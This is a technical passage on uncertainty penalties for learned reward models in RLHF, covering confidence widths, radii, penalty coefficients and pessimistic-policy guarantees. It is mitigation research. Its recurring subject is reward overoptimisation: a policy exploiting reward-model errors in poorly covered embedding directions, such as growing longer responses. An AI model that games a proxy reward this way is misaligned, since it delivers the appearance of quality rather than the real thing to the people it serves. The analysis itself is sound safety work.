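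√((h − v)ᵀΛ⁻¹(h − v)).

With v = (1, 0), the width of (1, 1) stays below 1 however small λ is. Subtracting v from every embedding doesn't change which response has the highest predicted reward, but it can greatly tighten the guarantee for pessimistic policies. A suggested rule of thumb is to set v to the most common embedding in the data.

Subtracting one fixed vector v from h does not remove what is specific to each prompt. If a prompt is about an unusual topic, the topic remains in h − v for every response to it. Another response to the same prompt is a better reference because it shares the topic. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average embedding of a set of reference responses from the average embedding of the policy's responses. Their stated aim is to keep the penalty from being too pessimistic, but if both averages cover the same prompts, any shift shared by all responses to a prompt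 also cancels. The margin then applies to how much better the policy is than the reference, which comparisons can determine.

Some training algorithms supply a reference automatically. They sample a group of responses to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. With a linear head, the advantage of response j over the average is

Aⱼ = wᵀ(hⱼ − h̄),

where h̄ is the group's mean embedding. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the weights of the head would have to move before Aⱼ changed sign. The answer is |Aⱼ|/‖hⱼ − h̄‖, and their method gives less influence to responses for which it is small. They measure movement of the weights by ordinary length because they want a method that works without the reward model's training data. If the data were available, measuring movement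 by √((w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ)) would turn the answer into |Aⱼ| divided by the elliptical width of hⱼ − h̄.

The drawback of the group mean is that it moves with the policy. If training gradually makes every response longer, the increase largely cancels from hⱼ − h̄, so the width does not reflect it. A reference drawn from the starting policy or the training data avoids this problem.

### Summing individual embeddings

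Zhang and colleagues use a reference but do not build their matrix from differences. Theirs adds up the outer products of all the individual embeddings, chosen and rejected:

M = λI + Σᵢ (h_w,ᵢ h_w,ᵢᵀ + h_l,ᵢ h_l,ᵢᵀ).

For any pair, expanding the products shows that

h_w h_wᵀ + h_l h_lᵀ = ½uuᵀ + ½ssᵀ, where s = h_w + h_l.

Both the uuᵀ and ssᵀ terms count as data in M, but only the uuᵀ term represents evidence from the comparison, because the label does not depend on s. The width from M is therefore at most √2 times the unweighted width from Λ, but it can be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor.

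Suppose there are 100 pairs in which one response has the embedding (1, 0.1) and the other (1, −0.1), with λ = 1. Summing over individual embeddings gives M = diag(201, 3). Each difference is ±(0, 0.2), so the difference matrix is Λ = diag(1, 5). The width of (1, 0) is about 0.07 under M and 1 under Λ. The width under M is too small because it treats the 200 responses as observations of the first weight, although the comparisons contain no information about that weight.

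Suppose the first coordinate stands for shortness and both responses in every training pair were short, so labellers never compared a short response with a long one. The policy then begins to write long responses, which changes this coordinate from 1 to −1. The table compares a short response like those in the training data with a long one that is otherwise the same.

| Matrix | Reference point | Width of short response (1, 0.1) | Width of long response (−1, 0.1) |
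|---|---|---|---|
| Individual embeddings | none | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Individual embeddings | (1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Differences | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Differences | (1, 0) | 0.04 | 2.00 |

Without a reference point, both matrices give the two responses equal widths, because the width depends on the square of the first coordinate. Only the matrix of differences, used with a reference point, clearly separates the familiar response from the unfamiliar one. Zhang and colleagues use individual embeddings with reference responses, and *RewardUQ* uses differences without a reference point.

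*RewardUQ* also bounds the gap between two responses by adding their separate margins. For the two training responses in this example, the separate widths add to 2.00, but the width of their difference is 0.09. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the shared first coordinate, and subtracting one reward from the other cancels it.

The choice of matrix can decide whether a policy exploits the gap in the data. The gradient of the loss on each pair is a multiple of u, so without a ridge penalty or weight decay, training the head on these pairs leaves its first weight at its initial value. If that value is −0.5, switching from the short response to the long one raises the predicted reward by 1, even though the data contain no evidence for the increase. Subtracting one width, measured from (1, 0), reduces this gain to 0.91 if the width comes from M, but turns it into a loss of 0.96 if the width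 comes from Λ.

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that a multiple of the width from M bounds the error, but it has a gap. The proof uses a vector G, the sum of every response's embedding multiplied by the error in its predicted probability of being chosen. The two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, so their errors are equal and opposite, and G is a sum of the differences between paired embeddings, each multiplied by an error. The proof then applies an inequality from work on other bandit models, which bounds (ŵ − w\*)ᵀM(ŵ − w\*) by a multiple of GᵀM⁻¹G. In the example, an error in the first weight makes the bounded quantity large while G remains zero, so the inequality cannot hold.

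M can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues also motivate it as a measure of similarity to the training responses, and a response unlike any of them may well have an unreliable score. But similarity to the training responses does not guarantee that the comparisons tested the traits a score depends on.

### When the two matrices agree

The two matrices agree on average if embeddings have a mean of zero and the two embeddings in a pair are uncorrelated. Expanding uuᵀ gives

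uuᵀ = h_w h_wᵀ + h_l h_lᵀ − h_w h_lᵀ − h_l h_wᵀ,

and under these conditions the last two terms average to zero. If the weights σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) were also the same for every pair, the data term in H would match the others up to scale.

Two answers to one prompt are rarely uncorrelated. They usually share a topic and a language, and often a style and an approximate length if the same model wrote both. Write each embedding as

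h(x, y) = μ + a(x) + b(x, y),

where μ is the overall mean, a(x) is the part common to responses to the prompt, and b(x, y) is specific to the response. Suppose that a and b have mean zero and covariances P and R, and that all these parts are independent of one another. Each pair then adds 2(μμᵀ + P + R) on average to the sum of individual embeddings, but only 2R to the sum of differences.

If μ were zero and P were exactly nine times R, the two embeddings in a pair would have a correlation of 0.9. Computing widths from individual embeddings would then overstate the amount of data tenfold in every direction, making the widths too small by a factor of about 3 wherever the data outweigh λ. Tuning the multiplier and λ could correct for that. But real prompts probably differ from one another mostly in subject, while answers to the same prompt differ more in wording, length and correctness. In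 that case P would not be proportional to R, and no single multiplier could correct the widths in every direction.

This also matters for penalties that measure distance from a distribution of individual responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalises each response's Mahalanobis distance in a compressed embedding space and describes the penalty as equivalent to a pessimistic objective. That equivalence would need a condition like zero-mean, uncorrelated embeddings if the pessimism is about rewards learned from comparisons.

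Subtracting the overall mean from every embedding removes μμᵀ but leaves P. Subtracting each pair's own mean removes both, because the two embeddings become u/2 and −u/2, whose outer products sum to ½uuᵀ. The result is half the difference matrix, and developers can correct for the factor of two by rescaling λ and the multiplier.

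## The confidence radius in theory and the coefficient in practice

The width must be multiplied by a confidence radius to give a margin of error. The radius is an upper bound on the distance √((ŵ − w\*)ᵀΛ(ŵ − w\*)) between the fitted and true weights, and theory gives a value for it that holds with a stated probability. In language-model training, developers instead use a far smaller multiplier, the penalty coefficient, which they tune.

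### The radius for ratings

When people rate responses one at a time, the radius of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is

B = σ√(2 log(1/δ) + log(det Λ/λᵈ)) + √λ S.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights stay within distance B of the estimate at every step.

The factor σ measures noise. The theorem requires noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The permitted failure probability δ enters only through a logarithm, so extra confidence is cheap. The number S is an upper limit on the length of w\*, which developers have to assume. The dimension enters through the determinant, since

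log(det Λ/λᵈ) = Σₖ log(1 + mₖ/λ),

where mₖ is the amount of data along axis k. If no embedding is longer than L, this sum is at most d log(1 + nL²/(dλ)). The radius therefore grows roughly as √d, and only very slowly with the number of ratings n.

The proof starts from the formula for the error in the weights. Writing z = Σᵢ εᵢhᵢ for the accumulated noise,

Λ^(1/2)(ŵ − w\*) = Λ^(−1/2)z − λΛ^(−1/2)w\*.

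The last term has length at most √λ S, because no eigenvalue of Λ is below λ. The bound on the noise term is called self-normalised because it measures z with a matrix built from the same embeddings. For any fixed vector v, the quantity exp(vᵀz/σ − ½Σᵢ(vᵀhᵢ)²) has an expected value of at most 1, however each embedding depended on the past. Averaging it over normally distributed v with covariance I/λ gives

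√(λᵈ/det Λ) × exp(zᵀΛ⁻¹z/(2σ²)),

which also has an expected value of at most 1. The chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the first term of B.

In the earlier example with Λ = diag(101, 2) and λ = 1, the 95% confidence radius is 3.36σ + S, compared with 2.45σ for the Bayesian ellipsoid. With 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 ratings, embeddings of length 1 and λ = 1, the confidence radius is at most about 115σ + S.

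### The radius for comparisons

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound for the Bradley-Terry model. They average the outer products of embedding differences instead of summing them, so their matrix is λ̄I + (1/n)Σᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance measured with this matrix is at most

C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λ̄S²),

where C is a constant whose value they leave unspecified. Multiplying by √n and writing λ = nλ̄ converts the bound to the summed matrix Λ:

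√((ŵ − w\*)ᵀΛ(ŵ − w\*)) ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λS²).

In this form, the radius no longer depends on the number of comparisons, except possibly through λ. More data narrow the margin by shrinking the width.

The curvature constant γ is the smallest value of σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) over all permitted reward gaps m, where σ is the logistic function. The proof compares the slope of the loss with its curvature. At the true weights, the slope comes entirely from label noise, and its length in the units set by the data is about √(d + log(1/δ)). Each comparison adds at least γuuᵀ to the curvature, so the minimum of the loss is at most roughly the slope divided by γ from the true weights.

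The constant shrinks exponentially because

1/γ = 2 + eᵐ + e^(−m),

with m now the largest permitted gap. At a gap of 8, labellers choose the worse response about once in 3,000 comparisons. Even 100,000 such comparisons would produce only about 34 dissenting labels, and these few labels carry almost all the information about whether the gap is 8 or, say, 9.

The lemma's statement and its proof use different values of m. If embeddings have length at most L and weights at most S, every reward lies between −LS and LS, so two rewards can differ by 2LS. Zhu and colleagues put LS in the exponent when they state the lemma but 2LS when they prove it. Latham and Moharrami (2026) restate the result with the correct factor of 2 in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. With 4,096 dimensions, 95% confidence, C = 1 and a negligible ridge term, the radius is about 3,600 if reward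 gaps stay within 4, but about 191,000 if the rewards themselves range from −4 to 4, because gaps can then reach 8.

### Reducing the dependence on the reward range

Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes the largest possible label noise and the smallest possible curvature for every pair, but the two cannot occur in the same pair. A pair with a large reward gap has low curvature because its label is almost certain.

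*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains a smaller radius from a confidence set based on the loss itself. The true weights are unlikely to fit the labels much worse than the best-fitting weights do, which limits the difference in loss. Dividing this difference by the curvature bounds the squared error, so the radius grows as 1/√γ instead of 1/γ. For comparisons of single responses, the squared radius is

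κ[log(1/δ) + d log(max{e, 4eSLn/d})] + 4λS²,

where κ is the inverse curvature. The table takes κ = 1/γ, 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, with embeddings of length at most 1 and λ = 1.

| Largest reward gap | Chance that the worse response wins | 1/γ | Radius growing as 1/γ, with C = 1 | Radius growing as 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 9.5 | 610 | 470 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 57 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
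| 8 | 0.03% | 2,983 | 191,000 | 9,200 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,028 | 1.4 million | 25,000 |

Other work reduces the effect of γ on the performance of an algorithm that chooses its own comparisons. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) credits Faury and colleagues (2020) with removing κ from bounds on the regret of logistic bandits, which is the total reward lost by not always making the best choice. Its own algorithm gradually moves towards comparing only options of similar quality, for which labels are most informative. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) works in stages for a similar reason. As the policy that supplies the comparison responses improves, the gap between those responses and the best ones shrinks by about one unit of reward per stage, so labellers rarely face a very uneven pair.

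A developer with a finished dataset can't use either strategy. They can use the smaller elliptical radius, but even 1,200 is far too large to be useful. Suppose that all 100,000 embedding differences have length 1 and are spread evenly over the 4,096 directions. Each direction then has about 24 units of data, and a new difference of length 1 has a width of 0.20. The margin is about 240 with a radius of 1,200 and about 720 with a radius of 3,600, although the assumptions already limit the gap to 4. Latham and Moharrami cap their error bound at the largest error that the assumed reward range allows. In this example the cap would always apply, so the elliptical part of the bound would contribute nothing. With a radius of 3,600, reducing the margin to 1 would require more than 50 billion comparisons.

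The ridge penalty that the theory suggests is equally impractical. When the data do not cover some directions, Zhu and colleagues propose λ̄ = (d + log(1/δ))/(S²γ²n). With L = 1, S = 2 and gaps of up to 4, that corresponds to λ of about 3.3 million in the summed matrix. The differences have length at most 2, so 100,000 of them contribute at most 400,000 in any direction, and the penalty would outweigh the data in every direction.

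### The multipliers that developers use

Zhang and colleagues choose the square of their multiplier b from 1, 5, 10 and 15, so b lies between 1 and 3.9. *RewardUQ* uses 0.5 for its Bayesian linear head. The value of 3,600 is roughly a thousand times the largest b and seven thousand times the *RewardUQ* value.

The ratios are only a rough guide, because Zhang and colleagues build their matrix from individual embeddings instead of differences between embeddings, and they measure the width from reference responses.

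The meaning of λ can change even within one method. *RewardUQ* uses the same λ in its loss, which averages over comparisons, and in its matrix, which sums over them. With 62,000 comparisons, λ = 0.01 in the averaged loss is equivalent to λ = 620 in a summed loss. For an embedding of length 1 in a direction without data, the width is 10 with λ = 0.01 and 0.04 with λ = 620, so a multiplier of 0.5 gives a margin of either 5 or 0.02.

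Zhang and colleagues present the choice of b as a choice of δ. A small δ gives a large confidence region and excessive pessimism, a large δ gives a region that may miss the true weights, and the best value is hard to know in advance. But no reasonable δ gives such small multipliers. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the theoretical radius by only about 0.03%, because d is much larger than log(1/δ).

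Loose constants in the theory also explain only part of the gap between the theoretical radius and the coefficient used in practice. Under the normal approximation to the posterior, an ellipsoid that contains all 4,096 weights with 95% probability has a radius of about 65, with distance measured by the Hessian H. Where the data outweigh the ridge penalty, distances are at least twice as large when measured with Λ, and at least √2 times as large with Zhang and colleagues' matrix. An ellipsoid of radius 3.9 therefore has practically no chance of containing the true weights.

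A margin for one response chosen in advance needs a much smaller coefficient, but 0.5 is small even for that. In well-covered directions, the posterior standard deviation is at least twice the unweighted width that *RewardUQ* computes. A margin of half that width is therefore at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and the interval it gives contains at most 20% of the posterior probability.

### What tuning keeps and what it gives up

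Multiplying every width by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so a tuned penalty still subtracts more from scores that have little support in the data, provided the matrix measures support correctly. Zhang and colleagues likewise use their theorem to compare the uncertainty of two responses. It bounds the error by b times the width plus a constant, and they drop the constant because it doesn't affect the comparison.

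The penalised score is no longer a lower bound on the true reward with any known probability, so a developer cannot use it to certify that a response meets some standard. The coefficient instead sets how much additional predicted reward makes up for weaker support in the training data.

That rate determines which response ranks higher. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the embedding (1, 0) had a score of 3.0 and a width of 0.10, while (1, 1) had a score of 3.2 and a width of 0.71. The penalty reverses their order once the coefficient exceeds about 0.33. With a coefficient of 3,600, the penalties would be about 360 and 2,600, and the scores would hardly matter. Training a policy on such a reward would mostly minimize the width. A smaller coefficient is therefore reasonable, but the bandit guarantee does not justify its value.

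### How developers choose the coefficient

During each training run, Zhang and colleagues track the average uncertainty of the policy's responses. Every 100 steps they also generate responses to validation prompts and record the average reward. They keep the checkpoint with the highest validation reward from each run. They then consider only the values of b² for which uncertainty levels off late in training, and choose the one whose checkpoint scores highest.

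The reward in this procedure is the proxy reward, which overoptimisation inflates. Choosing the coefficient by this reward alone would tend to favour the smallest one, because the penalty pulls the policy away from the highest proxy scores. Protection against overoptimisation therefore has to come from the requirement that uncertainty stay stable, which depends on the same widths whose reliability is in question. If the policy exploited a flaw in a direction that the matrix wrongly treats as well covered, the proxy reward would rise while the measured uncertainty stayed flat, and the result would still meet the procedure's criteria.

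The rule also complicates comparisons with ordinary PPO. In their experiments with human preference data, Zhang and colleagues selected the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward, but for their own method they required a high reward without a continuous increase in uncertainty. Some of the difference between the two policies could come from this more cautious choice.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward also makes the policy's updates smaller, much as a lower learning rate would. Zhang and colleagues compensate by using running averages to rescale the penalised reward to its original size. The same b could therefore have a different effect in an implementation without this step.

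*RewardUQ* evaluates uncertainty without training a policy. It fixes the multiplier at 0.5 for the Bayesian head and at 2 for both an ensemble of small heads and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. It then searches over learning rates and regularisation strengths, discards poorly calibrated settings, and ranks the rest by a score that favours confident correct predictions over confident errors. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap.

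The calibration test groups held-out comparisons by the upper bound on a response's chance of winning. It penalizes a group if the actual share of wins exceeds the average upper bound. A multiplier of zero passes if the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, and a very large multiplier always passes. Passing therefore does not establish that the intervals cover the true rewards of individual responses, which explains how a multiplier as small as 0.5 can do well on the test.

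The ranking score is more informative about the order of the widths. Suppose a reward model predicts 80% of preferences correctly. If none of its intervals overlap, its score is 0.40. If the intervals overlap for half of its errors but only a tenth of its correct predictions, the score rises to 0.58. The score therefore rewards a method for separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones, which a tuned penalty depends on. But the test uses an established comparison benchmark, and a coefficient that works there may be too small for the responses a policy finds after long optimisation.

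In a synthetic experiment, researchers could find the best coefficient for that experiment by choosing the one that gives the highest gold reward or the most wins according to the gold model. Developers lack an accurate gold model in practice, and if they had one, they could train the policy on it directly. Human ratings of a few trained policies are a more realistic substitute, but they require new labels for every coefficient tried.

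### Asymptotic intervals

Classical statistics offers a multiplier that needs no tuning. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a confidence interval that becomes exact as the number of comparisons grows. Their model allows some labellers to be more reliable than others. It multiplies the reward gap by a factor that depends on characteristics such as age and familiarity with language models, and the fitting procedure alternates between learning this factor and learning the reward. The 95% interval is

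ŵᵀh ± 1.96√(hᵀVh),

where V is the estimated covariance of ŵ, including the uncertainty about labellers' reliability. If every labeller were equally reliable, V would be the inverse of the Hessian without its ridge term. The interval is then 1.96 weighted widths on either side, and neither γ nor an unspecified constant appears.

The result assumes that the features are known, the reward is exactly linear in them, and the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow. The fitting procedure must also start close enough to the true parameters. Liu, Lu and Sun tested coverage in simulations with three reward features and 200 to 600 comparisons. For four chosen responses, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons, and about 95% of the time with 600.

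The application to a language model is far from those conditions. The embedding has 2,048 entries and the training set has about 34,000 pairs, which gives roughly 16 pairs per parameter, whereas the simulations had at least 40 per parameter. Coverage in the application is unknown because the true rewards are unknown.

The multiplier of 1.96 is also meant for one response chosen in advance. Liu, Lu and Sun use the lower end of the interval for best-of-n sampling with up to 128 candidates. Covering all 128 at once would require a multiplier of about 3.5 under the normal approximation, and covering the candidates for all 805 of their prompts would require about 5. Covering every possible embedding in 2,048 dimensions would require about 46. Small multipliers are therefore easier to defend for best-of-n sampling, where the list of candidates is finite and does not depend on the reward model's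 errors, than for policy training, where there is no such list.

Liu, Lu and Sun prove a guarantee for best-of-n sampling using an ellipsoid for the whole weight vector, and they note that the required confidence level depends on the dimension. The usual coefficient of 1.96 is too small to meet that requirement for a 2,048-dimensional embedding.

The method for comparing two language models makes a further approximation by adding the variances of the two responses' rewards, on the grounds that different models wrote them independently. However, the same estimated weights produce both scores, and adding the variances does not let their shared uncertainty cancel. Adding separate margins in *RewardUQ* has the same flaw. In one example, rewards of 0.494 and 0.472 lead to an interval for the gap from −1.138 to 1.183, which may be much too wide for this reason.

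### A coefficient derived from the KL penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the uncertainty penalty to the coefficient β of the KL penalty, which developers already have to set. They replace the single reward for each response with a probability distribution p. An imaginary adversary may substitute a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

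r̃ = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)} = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², where σ² is now the uncertainty about the reward and not the noise in a rating, the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by σ²/β. This costs σ²/(2β), so the effective reward is

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

The penalty is proportional to the variance, so it is quadratic in the width. In their experiments with human preference data, Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.05, which would make the variance coefficient 10. A response with a standard deviation of 0.1 would lose 0.1, the same as under a linear penalty with a multiplier of 1. A response with a standard deviation of 1 would lose 10. Compared with that linear penalty, the formula penalizes responses with some support less and those with almost none much more.

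The coefficient follows from β only because Hahami and colleagues use the same weight, β, to penalize the adversary for changing the reward distribution and the policy for moving away from its starting point. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two weights need not match. If the adversary's weight were cβ instead, the uncertainty penalty would be σ²/(2cβ), and c would need tuning just as b does. The sign is also a choice, since a Bayesian derivation in the same paper, with no adversary, adds σ²/(2β) to the reward.

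Two further assumptions are that the distribution is normal and that its variance is calibrated. A Bayesian linear head fitted to comparison data meets the first assumption only approximately. Errors in the variance matter more than they would if the coefficient were tuned, because tuning could compensate for them. Using the unweighted width instead of the posterior standard deviation would make the penalty at most a quarter of the correct size in well-covered directions.

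The derivation also lets the adversary choose different weights for each response, so the penalty includes uncertainty about reward shifts shared by every response to a prompt. An adversary limited to one set of weights for all responses could do less damage.

Hahami and colleagues report no training experiments, so whether 1/(2β) works better than a tuned coefficient is unknown. The formula cannot be applied in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic experiments, which set β to zero to provoke severe overoptimisation. For a normal distribution, this would make the penalty infinite for every response with any uncertainty.

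The KL penalty might make an uncertainty penalty unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for policies that use the estimated rewards without confidence bounds when the objective includes a KL penalty. For a fixed dataset, the result requires the data to cover the responses that one target policy uses. The proof relies on every candidate for the optimal policy staying within a bounded ratio of the starting policy's probabilities. If rewards span a range R, that ratio can be as large as e^(R/β). For R = 4 and β = 0.05, the bound is e⁸⁰, so it provides little practical protection when the KL penalty is this weak.

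## What pessimism guarantees

Pessimism means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in the confidence set. Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into a method for comparison data and proved a guarantee for it. They also constructed an example in which the policy with the highest fitted reward does badly and the pessimistic policy does well.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

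Let h̄(π) be the average embedding of the responses that a policy π gives, taken over all prompts. Because the reward is linear, the policy's average true reward depends only on this vector:

J(π) = w\*ᵀh̄(π).

Two policies with the same average embedding have the same average reward, even if their individual responses differ. Let width(g) = √(gᵀΛ⁻¹g), where Λ is the regularised sum of outer products of embedding differences.

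1. Find the weights ŵ that minimise the log-loss on the comparisons, among weight vectors of length at most S.
2. Form the confidence set, which contains every w with √((w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ)) ≤ B, where B is the confidence radius.
3. For each policy, calculate the lowest average reward that any w in the set allows, measured from a reference vector v: Ĵ(π) = ŵᵀ(h̄(π) − v) − B × width(h̄(π) − v).
4. Choose the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ.

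The formula in the third step applies the margin for a single response to the policy's average. Let g = h̄(π) − v. Within the ellipsoid, the weights ŵ − BΛ⁻¹g/width(g) give the lowest value of wᵀg. Zhu and colleagues also exclude weight vectors longer than S, which can only raise this lowest value, so the formula remains a lower bound on it.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let π\* be the policy with the highest true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ,

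J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2B × width(h̄(π\*) − v).

Zhu and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 when they state the theorem, but their proof ends with it.

The proof is short. Let J_v(π) = w\*ᵀ(h̄(π) − v), which differs from J(π) by the same constant for every policy. The loss J(π\*) − J(π̂) is then the sum of three differences:

- J_v(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*), the amount by which the worst case understates the best policy;
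- Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂), which cannot be positive because π̂ has the highest Ĵ;
- Ĵ(π̂) − J_v(π̂), which cannot be positive if w\* is in the confidence set, because Ĵ(π̂) is then at most the value that w\* gives.

So the loss is at most J_v(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*). The true weights and the worst-case weights both lie within B of ŵ, so they are at most 2B apart. The values they give π\* therefore differ by at most 2B × width(h̄(π\*) − v).

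Suppose developers skip the penalty and choose the policy π_ML with the highest fitted reward. The same argument gives

J(π\*) − J(π_ML) ≤ B × width(h̄(π\*) − v) + B × width(h̄(π_ML) − v).

The last term depends on the policy the optimiser finds, and it can be very large if that policy exploits an error in a direction with little data. The pessimistic bound contains only the width of the best policy, which does not depend on what the optimiser finds.

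### What the data have to cover

The theorem requires the comparisons to vary in the direction of h̄(π\*) − v, but they need not cover every response a policy could give. Zhu and colleagues state this condition using the average of the outer products instead of their sum. Their coverage coefficient is the norm of h̄(π\*) − v under the inverse of that average, and it equals √n times the width. If the coefficient and the radius B stay constant as comparisons accumulate, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

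The proof never uses the fact that π\* is the best policy. Any other policy π can take its place, so with the same probability

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2B × width(h̄(π) − v) for every π at once.

If the data cover the best policy poorly but cover a fairly good one well, the pessimistic policy does almost as well as the fairly good one, or better.

If v is the average embedding of the starting policy π₀, then Ĵ(π₀) = 0, so the chosen policy π̂ has Ĵ(π̂) ≥ 0. With probability 1 − δ, the true improvement of π̂ over π₀ is at least Ĵ(π̂), so training does not make the policy worse.

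This is a better argument for reference responses than the one Zhang and colleagues give. They argue that the references steer the policy well as long as their true reward is positive on average. But comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they cannot establish whether that average is positive.

Coverage also requires more than a nonzero chance of sampling every response. Latham and Moharrami assume that the data-generating policy gives every response some probability, but they warn that the guarantee can still be weak. For example, a response with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear among the 200,000 responses in 100,000 comparisons.

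### An example in which maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues' example has one prompt, four possible responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The best response is y₄. The dataset compares y₁ with y₂ many times, which reveals the second weight. It compares y₂ with y₃ only once, and this is the only evidence about the first weight. y₃ has a true reward 1 higher than y₂, but a labeller still prefers y₂ with probability 27%.

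The table shows what happens when the labeller does prefer y₂, assuming 1,000 comparisons of y₁ with y₂, a ridge penalty with λ = 1, and a fitted second weight that happens to equal the true one.

| Response | Embedding | True reward | Fitted reward | Width | Fitted reward − 2.5 × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −1.27 |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0.40 | 0.71 | −1.37 |
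| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The misleading label makes the first fitted weight positive, so y₁ gets the highest fitted reward. Choosing it loses 1.0 compared with y₄. More comparisons of y₁ with y₂ contain no information about the first weight, so the expected loss is at least 0.27 however many there are. Zhu and colleagues bound this loss more conservatively, at above 0.1. A stronger ridge penalty shrinks the first weight but leaves it positive, so y₁ still outranks y₄.

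The pessimistic method chooses y₄. Its width is about 1/√n, so the theorem's bound on the loss tends to zero as the dataset grows.

In this example, the selected response is not very sensitive to the multiplier. The true weights are 2.2 from the fitted ones in the units of Λ, so an ellipsoid of radius 2.5 contains them. But any multiplier between about 0.6 and 3.1 selects y₄, including those below 2.2, whose ellipsoids do not contain the true weights. Above about 3.2, the method selects y₃, which has no uncertainty, and loses 0.1.

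The choice of reference vector v matters more. Because y₃ has the embedding (0, 0, 0), measuring widths from zero is the same as measuring them from y₃. If the network added 5 to the third entry of every embedding, no comparison would change, but all four widths would rise to about 5. Then y₄ would outrank y₁ only if the multiplier exceeded 8. Setting v to the embedding of y₃ would restore the widths in the table.

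### The premises

The theorem depends on five premises.

- Labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. They share one reward function, and their choices are independent once the pairs are fixed.
- The true reward is exactly linear in features that are known in advance.
- No embedding is longer than L, and the true weight vector is no longer than S.
- The radius is large enough for the confidence set to contain the true weights with probability 1 − δ.
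- The optimiser finds the policy with the highest worst-case value, averaged over the prompts that the policy will face.

Zhu and colleagues treat the features as fixed to simplify the analysis, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the InstructGPT team could train the features further along with the head. Latham and Moharrami point out that a frozen neural network can supply suitable features, but that fitting a linear head to them does not show that the true reward is linear in those features. They also note that the confidence bound does not automatically apply to a reward model whose features and head were trained together. If the reward is not linear in the features, part of the error may remain however many comparisons people make.

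If the optimiser returns a policy whose worst-case value Ĵ is ε below the maximum, the difference Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂) in the proof is at most ε instead of at most zero, so the bound grows by only ε. Calculating Ĵ is the harder problem. Latham and Moharrami assume exact averages over prompts and responses, which is realistic for a short list of candidate responses but, as they say, a substantial assumption for unrestricted text.

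The guarantee also applies to an average over prompts, so a policy could satisfy it while giving poor answers to an uncommon type of prompt. The guarantee could also fail when users start to ask different questions. The labelled prompts, however, do not need to have the same distribution as the prompts the policy will receive, because they affect the result only through Λ.

### One event covers every policy

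All of these bounds follow from a single event, that the true weights lie in the confidence set. Whether this event occurs depends on the labels and has nothing to do with the policy. If it occurs, then for every policy

|ŵᵀ(h̄(π) − v) − w\*ᵀ(h̄(π) − v)| ≤ B × width(h̄(π) − v).

Latham and Moharrami note that such bounds hold even for policies chosen using the data. Zhang and colleagues trained policies for 1,500 steps in their experiments with a synthetic gold model. If the premises hold, a 95% confidence set would give valid margins for all 1,500 intermediate policies at once, with a 5% chance of failure in total rather than at each step.

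Policy drift alone does not invalidate the theorem. As the policy moves away from the training responses, its confidence width usually grows and the guarantee weakens, but the margin still covers the error.

The protection depends on linearity, which lets comparisons in one region determine rewards in another. If the true reward levels off or reverses outside the region that the data cover, linearity fails and drift exposes an error that the width does not measure. Drift is also harmful if developers keep training the reward model's features, because the embeddings and Λ become out of date.

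### Penalising responses or the whole policy

The method of Zhu and colleagues finds one worst-case w for the whole policy. Most practical penalties instead subtract a margin from each response's score, which allows each response its own worst-case weights. The two approaches have different costs:

- one shared worst case costs B × width(E[h] − v);
- separate worst cases cost B × E[width(h − v)].

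Here E is the average over the policy's responses. The width is a norm and therefore convex, so by Jensen's inequality the shared penalty, which is the width of the average, is at most the average of the widths. The two are equal only if every h − v points in the same direction.

The gap between separate and shared penalties can be large. Let Λ = diag(101, 2) and v = (1, 0), and suppose that a policy gives responses with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. Each response has a width of 0.71 relative to v, so separate penalties average 0.71B. The average embedding equals v, so the shared penalty is zero. Whatever the second weight is, it raises one response's reward by as much as it lowers the other's, so it doesn't affect the average reward.

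A shared worst case still assigns a charge to each response. Let g = h̄(π) − v. Scoring a response with the worst-case weights instead of ŵ reduces its reward, measured from v, by

B × (h − v)ᵀΛ⁻¹g / width(g).

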